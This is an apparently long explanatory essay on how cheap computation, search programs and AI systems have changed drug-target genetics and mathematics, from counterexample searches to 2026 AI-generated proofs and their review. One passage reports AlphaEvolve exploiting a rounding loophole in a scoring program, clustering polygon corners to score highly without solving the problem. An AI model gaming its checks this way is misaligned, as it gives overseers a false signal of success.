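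The best evidence that association studies are useful comes from drug companies' records. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease. For 7.3 percent, they found human genetic evidence linking the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Among the pairings that reached human trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to lead to an approved drug as those without it.

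The ratio was highest, at 3.7, when the evidence came from rare inherited disorders caused by damage to a single gene. For association studies it was above 2, and it rose with confidence that geneticists had identified the right gene. The advantage was greatest in the middle and late stages of trials, which test whether a drug works. Minikel and colleagues found no sign that variants with smaller effects, or those discovered more recently, were worse guides, which is the strongest answer to the objection about small effects.

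King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that drugs were more than twice as likely to be approved when the causal gene was clear. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that clinical trials that stopped early had genetic support less often than other trials.

The main limit of these studies is that most of the genetic evidence appeared after the drug programmes had begun. Companies therefore cannot have favoured those programmes because of that evidence. But as *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out, this leaves open how well a company would do if it chose its targets from a list of associations. King and colleagues, however, found that evidence from rare disorders predicted later successes. Minikel and colleagues also ignored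 whether a disease came from too much or too little activity in a gene, which a company must know before deciding whether to block or boost the protein.

Most associations do not lead to a drug. In an example from Minikel and colleagues, association studies have linked 862 genes to type 2 diabetes, but only three of these are targets of approved diabetes drugs and lack additional support from rare disorders. Of 19 genes linked to diabetes through rare disorders, four are targets of approved drugs. A company can learn a lot from genetic support for a drug already in trials, but it still has nearly all of its work to do if it starts from a list of 862 genes.

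That helps explain why a 180,000-fold fall in the cost of sequencing has not produced many more medicines. Only 4.8 percent of the pairings now in trials have genetic support. Even if the 2.6-fold advantage applied to all of them, the industry would get only about 8 percent more approvals than if none had it. Drugs inspired by genetics have also taken an average of 13 years to go from the discovery to a first trial and 21 years to reach approval, and most known associations are more recent than that.

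### Why measurement beat guessing

Cheap measurement raised the predictive validity of association studies, whereas faster drug screening let companies test more candidates with the same imperfect test. The candidates in an association study are genetic variants, and their number hardly changes when the study grows. The extra money pays for more participants, and each additional participant makes the test of every variant more accurate.

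The size of the improvement can be calculated. Suppose that the variants affecting a trait each explain 0.001 percent of the variation on average, and that their effects follow a bell curve. The correlation between their measured and true effects is then

r = √(Nq / (1 + Nq))

where N is the number of people and q is the average share explained, here 0.00001. With 10,000 people the correlation is 0.30, and with a million it is 0.95. A hundredfold increase in scale turns a poor test into an excellent one. In the enzyme laboratory, a hundredfold increase in the number of enzymes tested brought almost no gain, because the cheaper test was slightly less accurate.

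This improvement applies to finding associations, a statistical problem that more data can solve. More data of the same kind is much less useful for learning how a variant works or whether a drug will help.

The experts who chose candidate genes also had no way to learn from their mistakes. In their small studies, correct guesses produced positive results hardly more often than wrong ones, so geneticists with good and bad instincts would have had nearly the same record. Many of the first genomic regions linked to height contained no gene that biologists would have picked based on its known function.

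Expert knowledge did better where it rested on strong evidence. Genes that doctors had linked to rare disorders of bone growth lie near many of the common variants for height, and genes behind rare forms of diabetes have been the best source of drug targets for the common form. In these rare conditions, one mutation has such a large effect that studying a few affected families can be enough to identify the gene. Depression researchers had no comparable evidence for most of their 18 genes.

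Large studies still needed human judgment. Geneticists had to agree on a strict significance threshold, work out how to correct for ancestry, and persuade hundreds of research groups to pool their data. They settled the threshold and the correction method once, and a computer then applied both to every variant.

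## Computer search for counterexamples and constructions in mathematics

A single counterexample is enough to disprove a general mathematical claim, whereas geneticists need hundreds of thousands of volunteers to learn whether one variant affects height. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from n = 0 to 39, but it is false because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

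Mathematicians also search for constructions, objects that show something is possible, such as a network with more points than any known before. In the best cases, a computer can generate candidates with very little computation and a verifier can check each one exactly, so a single candidate that passes is enough to prove the result.

### Euler's sum-of-powers conjecture

Three cubes can add up to a cube, as in 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³, but two cannot. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that the pattern continues, so that it always takes at least n nth powers to make another nth power. Four fifth powers should then never add up to a fifth power. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, reported that a direct search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its day, had found

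27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

"Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers" (1966) is two sentences long. It reports a computer search that found 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, where both sides equal 61,917,364,224. This disproved Euler's conjecture that at least five positive fifth powers are needed to sum to a fifth power. There are about 18 million ways to choose four positive whole numbers below 144, allowing repeats, which a computer of 1966 could check but a person could not check by hand.

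Lander and Parkin's equation disproves Euler's conjecture but doesn't show why it fails. Twenty years later, Noam Elkies used theory to find a method that produces infinitely many counterexamples for fourth powers.

### The Mertens conjecture

The Mertens conjecture was also false, but a direct search would almost certainly never have shown it. The conjecture was that a running total, M(x), always stays between −√x and √x. Each whole number from 1 to x that is not divisible by a square larger than 1 adds 1 to the total if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. For example, M(10) is −1, because 1, 6 and 10 add 1 each and 2, 3, 5 and 7 subtract 1 each.

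Franz Mertens published a table up to 10,000 in 1897 and called a limit of √x "very probable". Robert von Sterneck extended the calculations to 5 million and proposed a stricter limit of half of √x for all numbers above 200. The stricter limit first fails at 7,725,030,629.

In *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* (1985), Odlyzko and te Riele proved that the original limit fails too, but they did not find a number where it fails. They suspected that there is none below 10²⁰ and perhaps none below 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion numbers a second would take about 30 trillion years to reach 10³⁰.

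Odlyzko and te Riele relied on a formula that expresses M(x)/√x as a sum of infinitely many waves, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The waves have different frequencies and mostly cancel out. But 70 of the largest would add up to about 1.08 if they all peaked at the same place, which would be enough to break the limit. Such a place was hard to find. They expected the first one to lie where the natural logarithm of x is around 10⁷⁰, which means x has more than 10⁶⁹ digits.

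Te Riele had already spent several hundred hours of computer time on an older method, raising the sum to 0.86. He concluded that this method was unlikely to reach 1 on the machines of the time. Then Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász invented a fast procedure for finding short vectors in a grid, and Odlyzko and te Riele restated their own problem as one about short vectors. They spent about 40 hours calculating 2,000 zeros to 100 digits and another 10 hours on the search, which produced a sum above 1.06. They credited the new procedure rather than faster computers, since they had used much less computer time than te Riele had before. *The Mertens conjecture* (te Riele, 2015) gives 1.6383 as the best value by then.

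The Mertens conjecture would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, so disproving the conjecture saved other mathematicians from trying to prove the hypothesis that way.

### Calculations that suggested a conjecture

Around 1960, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used Cambridge University's EDSAC computer to study elliptic curves, which are defined by equations such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians want to know how many solutions such an equation has in fractions, and no known method always gives the answer.

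It is much easier to count solutions among remainders. After division by 5 the only possible remainders are 0 to 4, which leaves 25 pairs of x and y to try, and five of them satisfy the equation. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer made such counts for many primes p. They added one to each count, by convention, to get N_p, and multiplied together the ratios N_p/p for all primes up to some limit P. The product seemed to grow like

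C × (log P)^r

where C is a constant for each curve and r is the number of independent fractional solutions of infinite order, meaning solutions that generate endlessly many others. So the easy counts seemed to give the answer to the hard question. Mathematicians have proved the resulting conjecture only in special cases, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a full proof. The computer made the counting cheap, but Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had to think of comparing the two kinds of solution.

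### How a satisfiability solver works

A search must cover every possibility to prove that no counterexample or construction exists. Satisfiability solvers are programs that can sometimes do this without checking each possibility individually.

Suppose we want to colour the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour (a and b may be equal). There are 32 colourings. The solver treats each number as a variable that is true for red and false for blue, and each sum as two rules, "not all red" and "not all blue". It can then reason as follows:

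1. Make 1 red. Swapping the two colours everywhere changes nothing, so this excludes no real possibility.
2. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must be blue.
3. Since 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must be red.
4. Since 1 + 4 = 5, the number 5 must be blue.
5. Since 2 + 3 = 5, the number 3 must be red.
6. But 1 + 3 = 4, and all three are now red.

No colouring works. If we stop at 4, the number 3 can be blue, so colouring 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue works.

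In this example, every step after the first follows from the rules. In a larger problem, the solver eventually has to guess a colour because the rules don't force one. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and adds a rule that forbids the combination of colours that caused it. One such rule can exclude an enormous number of colourings.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

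The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer to a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 where a² + b² = c². The question was whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825.

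In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved by computer that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one colour, and that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The first result needed only one example of such a colouring, which a computer can check in a second. For the second, they had to exclude every colouring, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can rebuild the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time. Checking it takes another 16,000.

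Several choices they made beforehand made the search feasible. They left out any triple containing a number that belongs to no other triple, because that number can always be coloured last. Repeating this reduced the problem from 6,494 numbers to 3,745, which still leaves 2³⁷⁴⁵ colourings, a number with 1,128 digits. They fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples, then split the problem into a million smaller ones by choosing colours for a few influential numbers in each.

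A scoring formula determined which numbers to colour first. The researchers estimated that the calculation would take 300,000 processor hours with the standard settings. After Heule adjusted the constants in the formula by hand, the calculation took 35,000 hours. On their 800 processor cores, this reduced the running time from an estimated 16 days to about two.

The failure at 7,825 has a short explanation. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 the same colour, and gives 625 and 7,800 the opposite colour. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot be either colour. But only the computer has established that those four numbers must have those colours. Heule and colleagues describe solver proofs as, to a human reader, "a giant heap of random information", and they don't know whether there is a proof that people could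 follow.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Heule improved his search program by hand. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, use a language model to improve programs. A person first writes a scoring program and a simple starting program. The language model then receives some of the highest-scoring programs so far as examples and proposes a changed version, which a computer runs and scores. This loop can repeat thousands or millions of times, and a bad proposal wastes only computing time.

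FunSearch's best-known result concerns a generalised version of the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. Mathematicians call a collection of cards that contains no set a cap set. The largest cap set in the original game has 20 cards, and the general problem is to find how large a cap set can be when the cards have more features.

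With eight features there are 6,561 cards. FunSearch evolved a short program that gave each card a priority, and a fixed routine added the cards in that order, skipping any that would complete a set. The best program gave 512 cards, beating the previous record of 496. FunSearch also raised the general lower bound on the rate at which cap sets grow with each added feature from 2.2180 to 2.2202, which DeBardeleben reports as the largest improvement in 20 years. The best upper bound is about 2.756, so most of the gap between the bounds remains.

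AlphaEvolve can change longer programs, and it can improve its search method as well as the mathematical object it is looking for. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it often finds different search methods for different phases of one problem.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Programmers can split a large grid into smaller ones and apply the method repeatedly, so for grids of 4,096 rows the new method needs about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's, though the number of additions also matters in practice. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 grid sizes, matched the best known method for 38, improved on it for 14 and fell short on two.

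Mathematicians soon improved on some of these results. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found a method that also takes 48 multiplications but does not need complex numbers. AlphaEvolve had also found a set of 54,265 whole numbers with many more differences than sums, which raised the record for the measure of this imbalance from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Within days, Robert Gerbicz reached 1.17305 with a set of more than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ numbers. No computer could list a set of that size, but Gerbicz could describe it with a formula and calculate how many sums and differences it has.

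AlphaEvolve also leaves work for people to do. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes experts reviewing AlphaEvolve's output, verifying the numbers and reconstructing missing arguments.

### The degree-diameter table

Suppose an airline allows each airport at most three direct routes and wants every journey to take at most two flights. From any airport, passengers can reach three others directly and two more from each of those, so the network can have at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 airports. A network with exactly ten exists. The *degree* is the largest number of links at any point, here 3, and the *diameter* is the largest number of steps between any two points, here 2. In general, a network with degree Δ and diameter D has at most

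1 + Δ + Δ(Δ − 1) + … + Δ(Δ − 1)^(D−1)

points. For most combinations, nobody knows how close to this limit a real network can come.

Francesc Comellas of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya maintains a table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of degree and diameter. In *Sixty Years of the Degree-Diameter Problem*, Comellas (2023) said that the previous fifteen years had produced little more than a few small networks that were hard to find. The records began to fall quickly in 2026, and by 7 October DeBardeleben had counted 192 replacements across 80 of the 126 combinations.

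UPC's *Largest Known (Degree, Diameter)-Graphs* lists who found each network and with what tools. This is the record for degree 5 and diameter 7, where the upper limit is 27,306 points:

| Date | Points | AI tools credited |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | 5,516 | None |
| 30 September 2026 | 5,824 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |
| 6 October 2026 | 5,894 | Claude |
| 7 October 2026 | 5,896 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 |
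| 15 October 2026 | 6,000 | Claude Fable |

Nishant Bhakar, who discovered the network with 6,000 points, built it from two copies of a 3,000-element group, an algebraic structure that describes symmetries. He and Claude then had to find only five suitable elements of the group, and the symmetry determined all 15,000 links. Mathematicians had worked out this kind of construction decades earlier.

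The credits are good evidence that people used AI to find the new records, but they don't show how many would have been found without it. Comellas (2026), in *Table of Large Degree/Diameter Graphs*, says that in 2024 he found networks for 13 combinations with essentially the same program he had used in 1994. Faster computers and renewed interest can therefore produce a burst of results without any AI. Interest clearly grew in 2026, when several contributors competed and sometimes beat each other's records within a day. In January, before that year's burst, Marston Conder set a record for degree 5 and diameter 5 with no AI credited.

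The count of 192 also gives every replacement the same weight. For degree 6 and diameter 6, UPC lists three successive records between 27 August and 4 September that added only six points, from 7,932 to 7,938. AI probably sped up the work, since its users quickly beat records that had stood since 2006, but the table doesn't show how large the speedup was.

UPC credits Rishabh Rajiv, working with AI coding agents, with a far larger improvement, which raised the record for degree 10 and diameter 5 from 14,047 to 33,397 points. The upper limit is 73,811. In 1981 the mathematician Delorme made a large network by folding a highly symmetric one in half, so that pairs of points merged. The network needed for degree 10 lacks the kind of symmetry Delorme used, so Rajiv's construction relies on another, which merges points in groups of up to four. Adapting the idea to degree 11 then raised that record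 from 20,952 to 37,628. It is unclear whether Rajiv or the agents thought of the idea. Other people could understand the construction and build on it, which is much harder with a network found by trial and error.

### Where search fails

Some records have hardly improved. The largest known network with degree 3 and diameter 6 has had 132 points since 1998, although the upper limit is 190. In 2025 and 2026, Comellas and another contributor found 22 different networks of that size but none larger. The maximum may be 132, or larger networks may be of a kind that nobody has searched for. Proving that 132 is the maximum would require excluding every larger network, as Heule and colleagues excluded every colouring, and there may be far too many networks to check.

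Theory does not always make a huge search manageable. Before they disproved the Mertens conjecture, Odlyzko and te Riele considered another way to refute it, which required excluding about 10¹⁰⁷ possible equations. The best method they knew would have needed about 10⁵⁴ operations, and they thought computers could realistically manage 10¹⁵ at most.

Search also needs a score that rises as candidates get closer to success. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes AlphaEvolve as designed mainly to find objects with good numerical properties. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who tested it, reported that it did poorly on a problem about the distribution of primes, failing to use the problem's structure even with hints from experts.

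A program can also get a high score without solving the problem. In one of Tao's examples, the team wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Computers usually round decimals, so the scoring program treated distances as equal if they differed by only a tiny amount. AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, so the distances between them were all nearly zero and counted as equal. Tao recommended exact arithmetic, or scores calculated for the worst possible rounding error, and said designing a scoring program without such loopholes took considerable human effort.

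## Automated theorem proving and the checking of proofs

AlphaEvolve could get a high score on the polygon problem without solving it because the scoring program rounded its numbers. A program that checks complete proofs is much harder to exploit this way, because every step has to follow exactly from earlier ones. Such programs have existed since the late 1960s, but for most of that time people had to find the proof themselves and then spend months or years rewriting it in a form a computer could check. In 2026 AI systems began doing both jobs, and mathematicians received more proofs than they could read.

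### Finding a proof and checking one

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people write proofs for a computer to check. Many mathematicians now use one called Lean. Here is a Lean proof that two odd numbers add up to an even number:

```
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m + 1)
    (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n + 1) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
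  use m + n + 1
  omega
```

1. The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), a and b.
2. The second assumes that a is odd, meaning that a = 2m + 1 for some m.
3. The third assumes the same about b, with some number n.
4. The fourth states the claim, that a + b is twice some number k. The word `by` starts the proof.
5. The fifth takes the m from the first assumption and labels the equation a = 2m + 1 as `hm`.
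6. The sixth does the same for n.
7. The seventh proposes m + n + 1 as the number k.
8. The last calls a procedure for simple arithmetic, which confirms that (2m + 1) + (2n + 1) = 2(m + n + 1).

The only idea in the proof is in line 7. Writing `use m + n` there would cause an error at line 8. Lean checks the proof in moments, and the check is the same whether a professor or an unreliable language model wrote it. Even the arithmetic procedure has to produce a detailed proof, which a small core program then checks, so mathematicians mainly have to trust that core.

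Lean does not check whether a theorem means what its author intended. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and a person who forgets this can prove something quite different from what they intended. People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains, and for the theorem above this means reading four lines.

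### Three famous computer proofs

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours ruling out all of them. Many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof they could not check by reading, and their doubts faded slowly. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant had checked throughout.

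Appel and Haken had planned their proof themselves and used the computer for the cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof that people had sought for 60 years. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three rules are enough to derive all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the rules say that order and grouping do not matter when adding. The third is

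n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where + can be read as "or" and n as "not". McCune's program proved that the rules suffice after about eight days of searching. It had help from an earlier mathematician, Steve Winker, who had shown that it would be enough to derive one particular simpler condition.

In the third case, the main difficulty was checking the proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct, but they could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then organised a formal proof. He expected it to take about 20 years of work, and his team finished in 2014, 11 years after starting.

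### Why ordinary mathematics changed little

These successes remained unusual, largely because the number of possible proofs grows fast with their length. If a program can take any of 20 steps at each point, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, sequences of ten steps. A computer that tries a billion sequences a second would get through them in about three hours. The same computer would need more than three billion years to try every sequence of 20 steps.

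If a mathematician guesses the intermediate statement, or lemma, that the 20-step proof reaches halfway, the computer can look for two ten-step proofs instead, which takes about six hours. Automated provers worked well when a person supplied good lemmas, as Winker had for the Robbins problem, but choosing them was usually the hard part of the research.

Checking proofs by computer also took too much work for everyday use. In a journal article, a mathematician can write that a step "clearly" follows or cite a result from 1950, but a proof assistant needs every detail, including a proof of the 1950 result. Few mathematicians wanted to spend years confirming something they already believed. The work decreased as volunteers built a shared library of formal proofs for Lean, because each new proof could use the theorems already there.

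### The Equational Theories Project

In September 2024 Terence Tao started a project that suited these tools unusually well. It covered 4,694 simple laws about a single operation ∘, such as the commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, and the associative law, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z). The goal was to determine, for each ordered pair of laws, whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 questions, or about 22 million.

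For example, taking the average of two numbers is commutative, but averaging 0 with 0 and then averaging the result with 8 gives 4, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 8 gives 2. So the commutative law does not imply the associative one. Computers settled most of the false implications by trying small multiplication tables, and many of the true ones by substituting one expression into another. They could often combine answers, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

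Less than three weeks after the start, only 826 cases (about 0.004 percent) remained open. Settling these took months. The participants had to invent new ways of building counterexamples, often infinite ones, and write the proofs in Lean. They completed the formal version in April 2025. About 37 percent of the implications were true. Dozens of people, many of whom had never met, could work together because Lean checked every contribution. Language models played only a small part.

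### Erdős problems and the unit distance conjecture

AI systems took on a larger role with the more than one thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI's GPT-5 contributed to several by searching the literature and generating proofs, with experts correcting its work. In remarks that Cunningham and Shetty collected by April 2026, Tao said that people had solved fifty-odd Erdős problems with the help of AI and that about six hundred remained. He thought AI had been very good at finding the easiest problems on a long list.

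Tao compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air. In a mountain range, they can reach the tops of the lowest walls, including some that nobody had climbed. But he said the tools either solve a problem or fail, and had been very bad at making partial progress that others could build on. He expected a few more problems to be solved with each big advance in the models.

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model solved a harder Erdős problem by disproving his conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a flat surface. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs, and finer grids do somewhat better. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better than these grids, and that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

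The disproof is the clearest case so far of an AI proof that people checked, understood and could then use. Independent mathematicians checked it, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove the conjecture, told reporters he was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof has already inspired further work.

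The ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August came with Lean proofs, but AI agents rather than outside mathematicians had reviewed the 249-page write-up. OpenAI wrote that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them. Lean checks only that a proof is valid, so someone who knows the field still has to judge how much of it is new.

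### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that moves smoothly at first to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its system had proved that the equations do allow this.

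In the proof, a smooth force sets a resting fluid spinning in a vortex that narrows, lengthens and speeds up without limit. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found a proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a released model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. An OpenAI researcher told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

The official problem allows an outside force in a proof of breakdown, so the result is one of the accepted ways of settling it. The result does not show whether breakdown can occur without one.

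Mathematicians who spoke to NPR two weeks later believed the proof was correct. But James Maynard of Oxford says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof's 166 dense pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when International Business Times published *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* that month, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

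The agents built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, who had worked out how to combine infinitely many smooth flows into one that breaks down. Their method required a force that was not smooth, and the remaining step was to find a smooth one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already using AI models to extend this work, and OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours of their success. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

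### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced them after being given about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. The results therefore took far less computing than the Navier–Stokes proof.

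Dividing 372 by 4,000 suggests a success rate of about 9 percent, but this is only a rough guide because one group may answer several problems and OpenAI published only results it considered significant. If failed attempts also took three hours each, the total computing time was about 32 hours for each published group. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to name the problems its model failed to solve, which would help others interpret the successes.

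By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total, but the share with errors is probably higher, because nobody had yet read most of the manuscripts closely. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious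 ones.

One of the most important claims is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If the conjecture is true, computers cannot efficiently find better approximate solutions to many optimisation problems than known methods do (assuming, as is standard, that some problems are too hard for any efficient method). The proof has been checked in Lean, but the day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human yet understood almost any of the new proofs. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found much of the manuscript unclear, with many references to earlier work and no explanation of why it was relevant.

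Other readers had similar trouble. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about one aspect, telling reporters that the citations of other people's work were better in the papers he looked at.

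### The announcements of 26 October

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October and tried different ways of having experts examine them. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no method for solving satisfiability problems can be dramatically faster than trying every possibility. OpenAI published the argument and a Lean proof, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, and a group that included two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis was due to verify and explain it. OpenAI released another result, a claimed proof of the local smoothing conjecture about how waves spread, directly to the public to examine. The company says this proof also settles two other well-known conjectures.

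The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium Prize Problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only the first part. On 10 November a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee had checked that about a million lines of Lean code proved the right statement. It said it did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet shared with anyone else.

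*Secret Unified Physics Slop* reports that OpenAI's own advisory group of mathematicians had called for immediate release of the details. The group advised AI companies against giving selected people early access, partly because a company could use those people's reputations for its own benefit. It preferred results to be posted in public archives, with funding for the experts who analyse them.

### Review and understanding

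Formal checking is now much faster than it was for the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours to formalise, and the Yang–Mills proof took about five weeks to go from the written version to completed Lean code. AI systems did most of the formalisation, so the backlog of proofs without a formal check may shrink quickly.

Until it does, the backlog is large. Suppose 58 percent of the 372 groups from October, or about 216, still need human referees, and each takes two specialists two weeks. That adds up to 864 weeks of work, or almost 19 years for one person working 46 weeks a year. Several hundred referees could finish in about a month, but for many of these problems only a few people know the field well enough.

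A complete set of Lean proofs would reduce this work to checking the statements, usually a far shorter task, but it would not help anyone understand the results. In August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof about frictionless fluids, but the explanation their AI models wrote was barely readable. According to Scientific American, they then started working through it step by step to write a version other researchers could follow. They had not finished when the rumours reached OpenAI.

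The importance of understanding a proof depends on what people want from it. A computer scientist who wants to know whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true needs only a reliable answer. Buckmaster had hoped that studying the Navier–Stokes problem would produce tools for understanding complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence. A correct but unreadable proof does not provide those tools. AI systems may learn to explain their proofs better, and OpenAI plans to improve the exposition and citations in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. For now, understanding is the slowest step for many of these results, though checking is the slowest for those without Lean proofs.

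### The case that discovery has sped up

Even so, mathematicians probably learned the answers to more long-standing questions in the second half of 2026 than in any earlier six-month period. Many of the problems were famous before any AI system could attempt them, so OpenAI did not choose them to suit its model. Michael Douglas of Harvard told reporters that the October release began a new era for mathematics.

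The Yang–Mills result shows how a shortage of skilled labour can hold up a discovery. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, but it was very complicated. He thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, mathematicians had the main ideas but too few people to carry them out, a shortage that cheap execution should relieve. Witten also thinks a solution to the second part of the problem, which has no comparable work to build on, is probably still far off.

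For other results, AI may have saved only months. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own on unique games when they heard rumours of an AI proof. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the more specialised questions in the October release. They suspect that the model generated these itself, in which case the total includes questions that nobody had been waiting to see answered.

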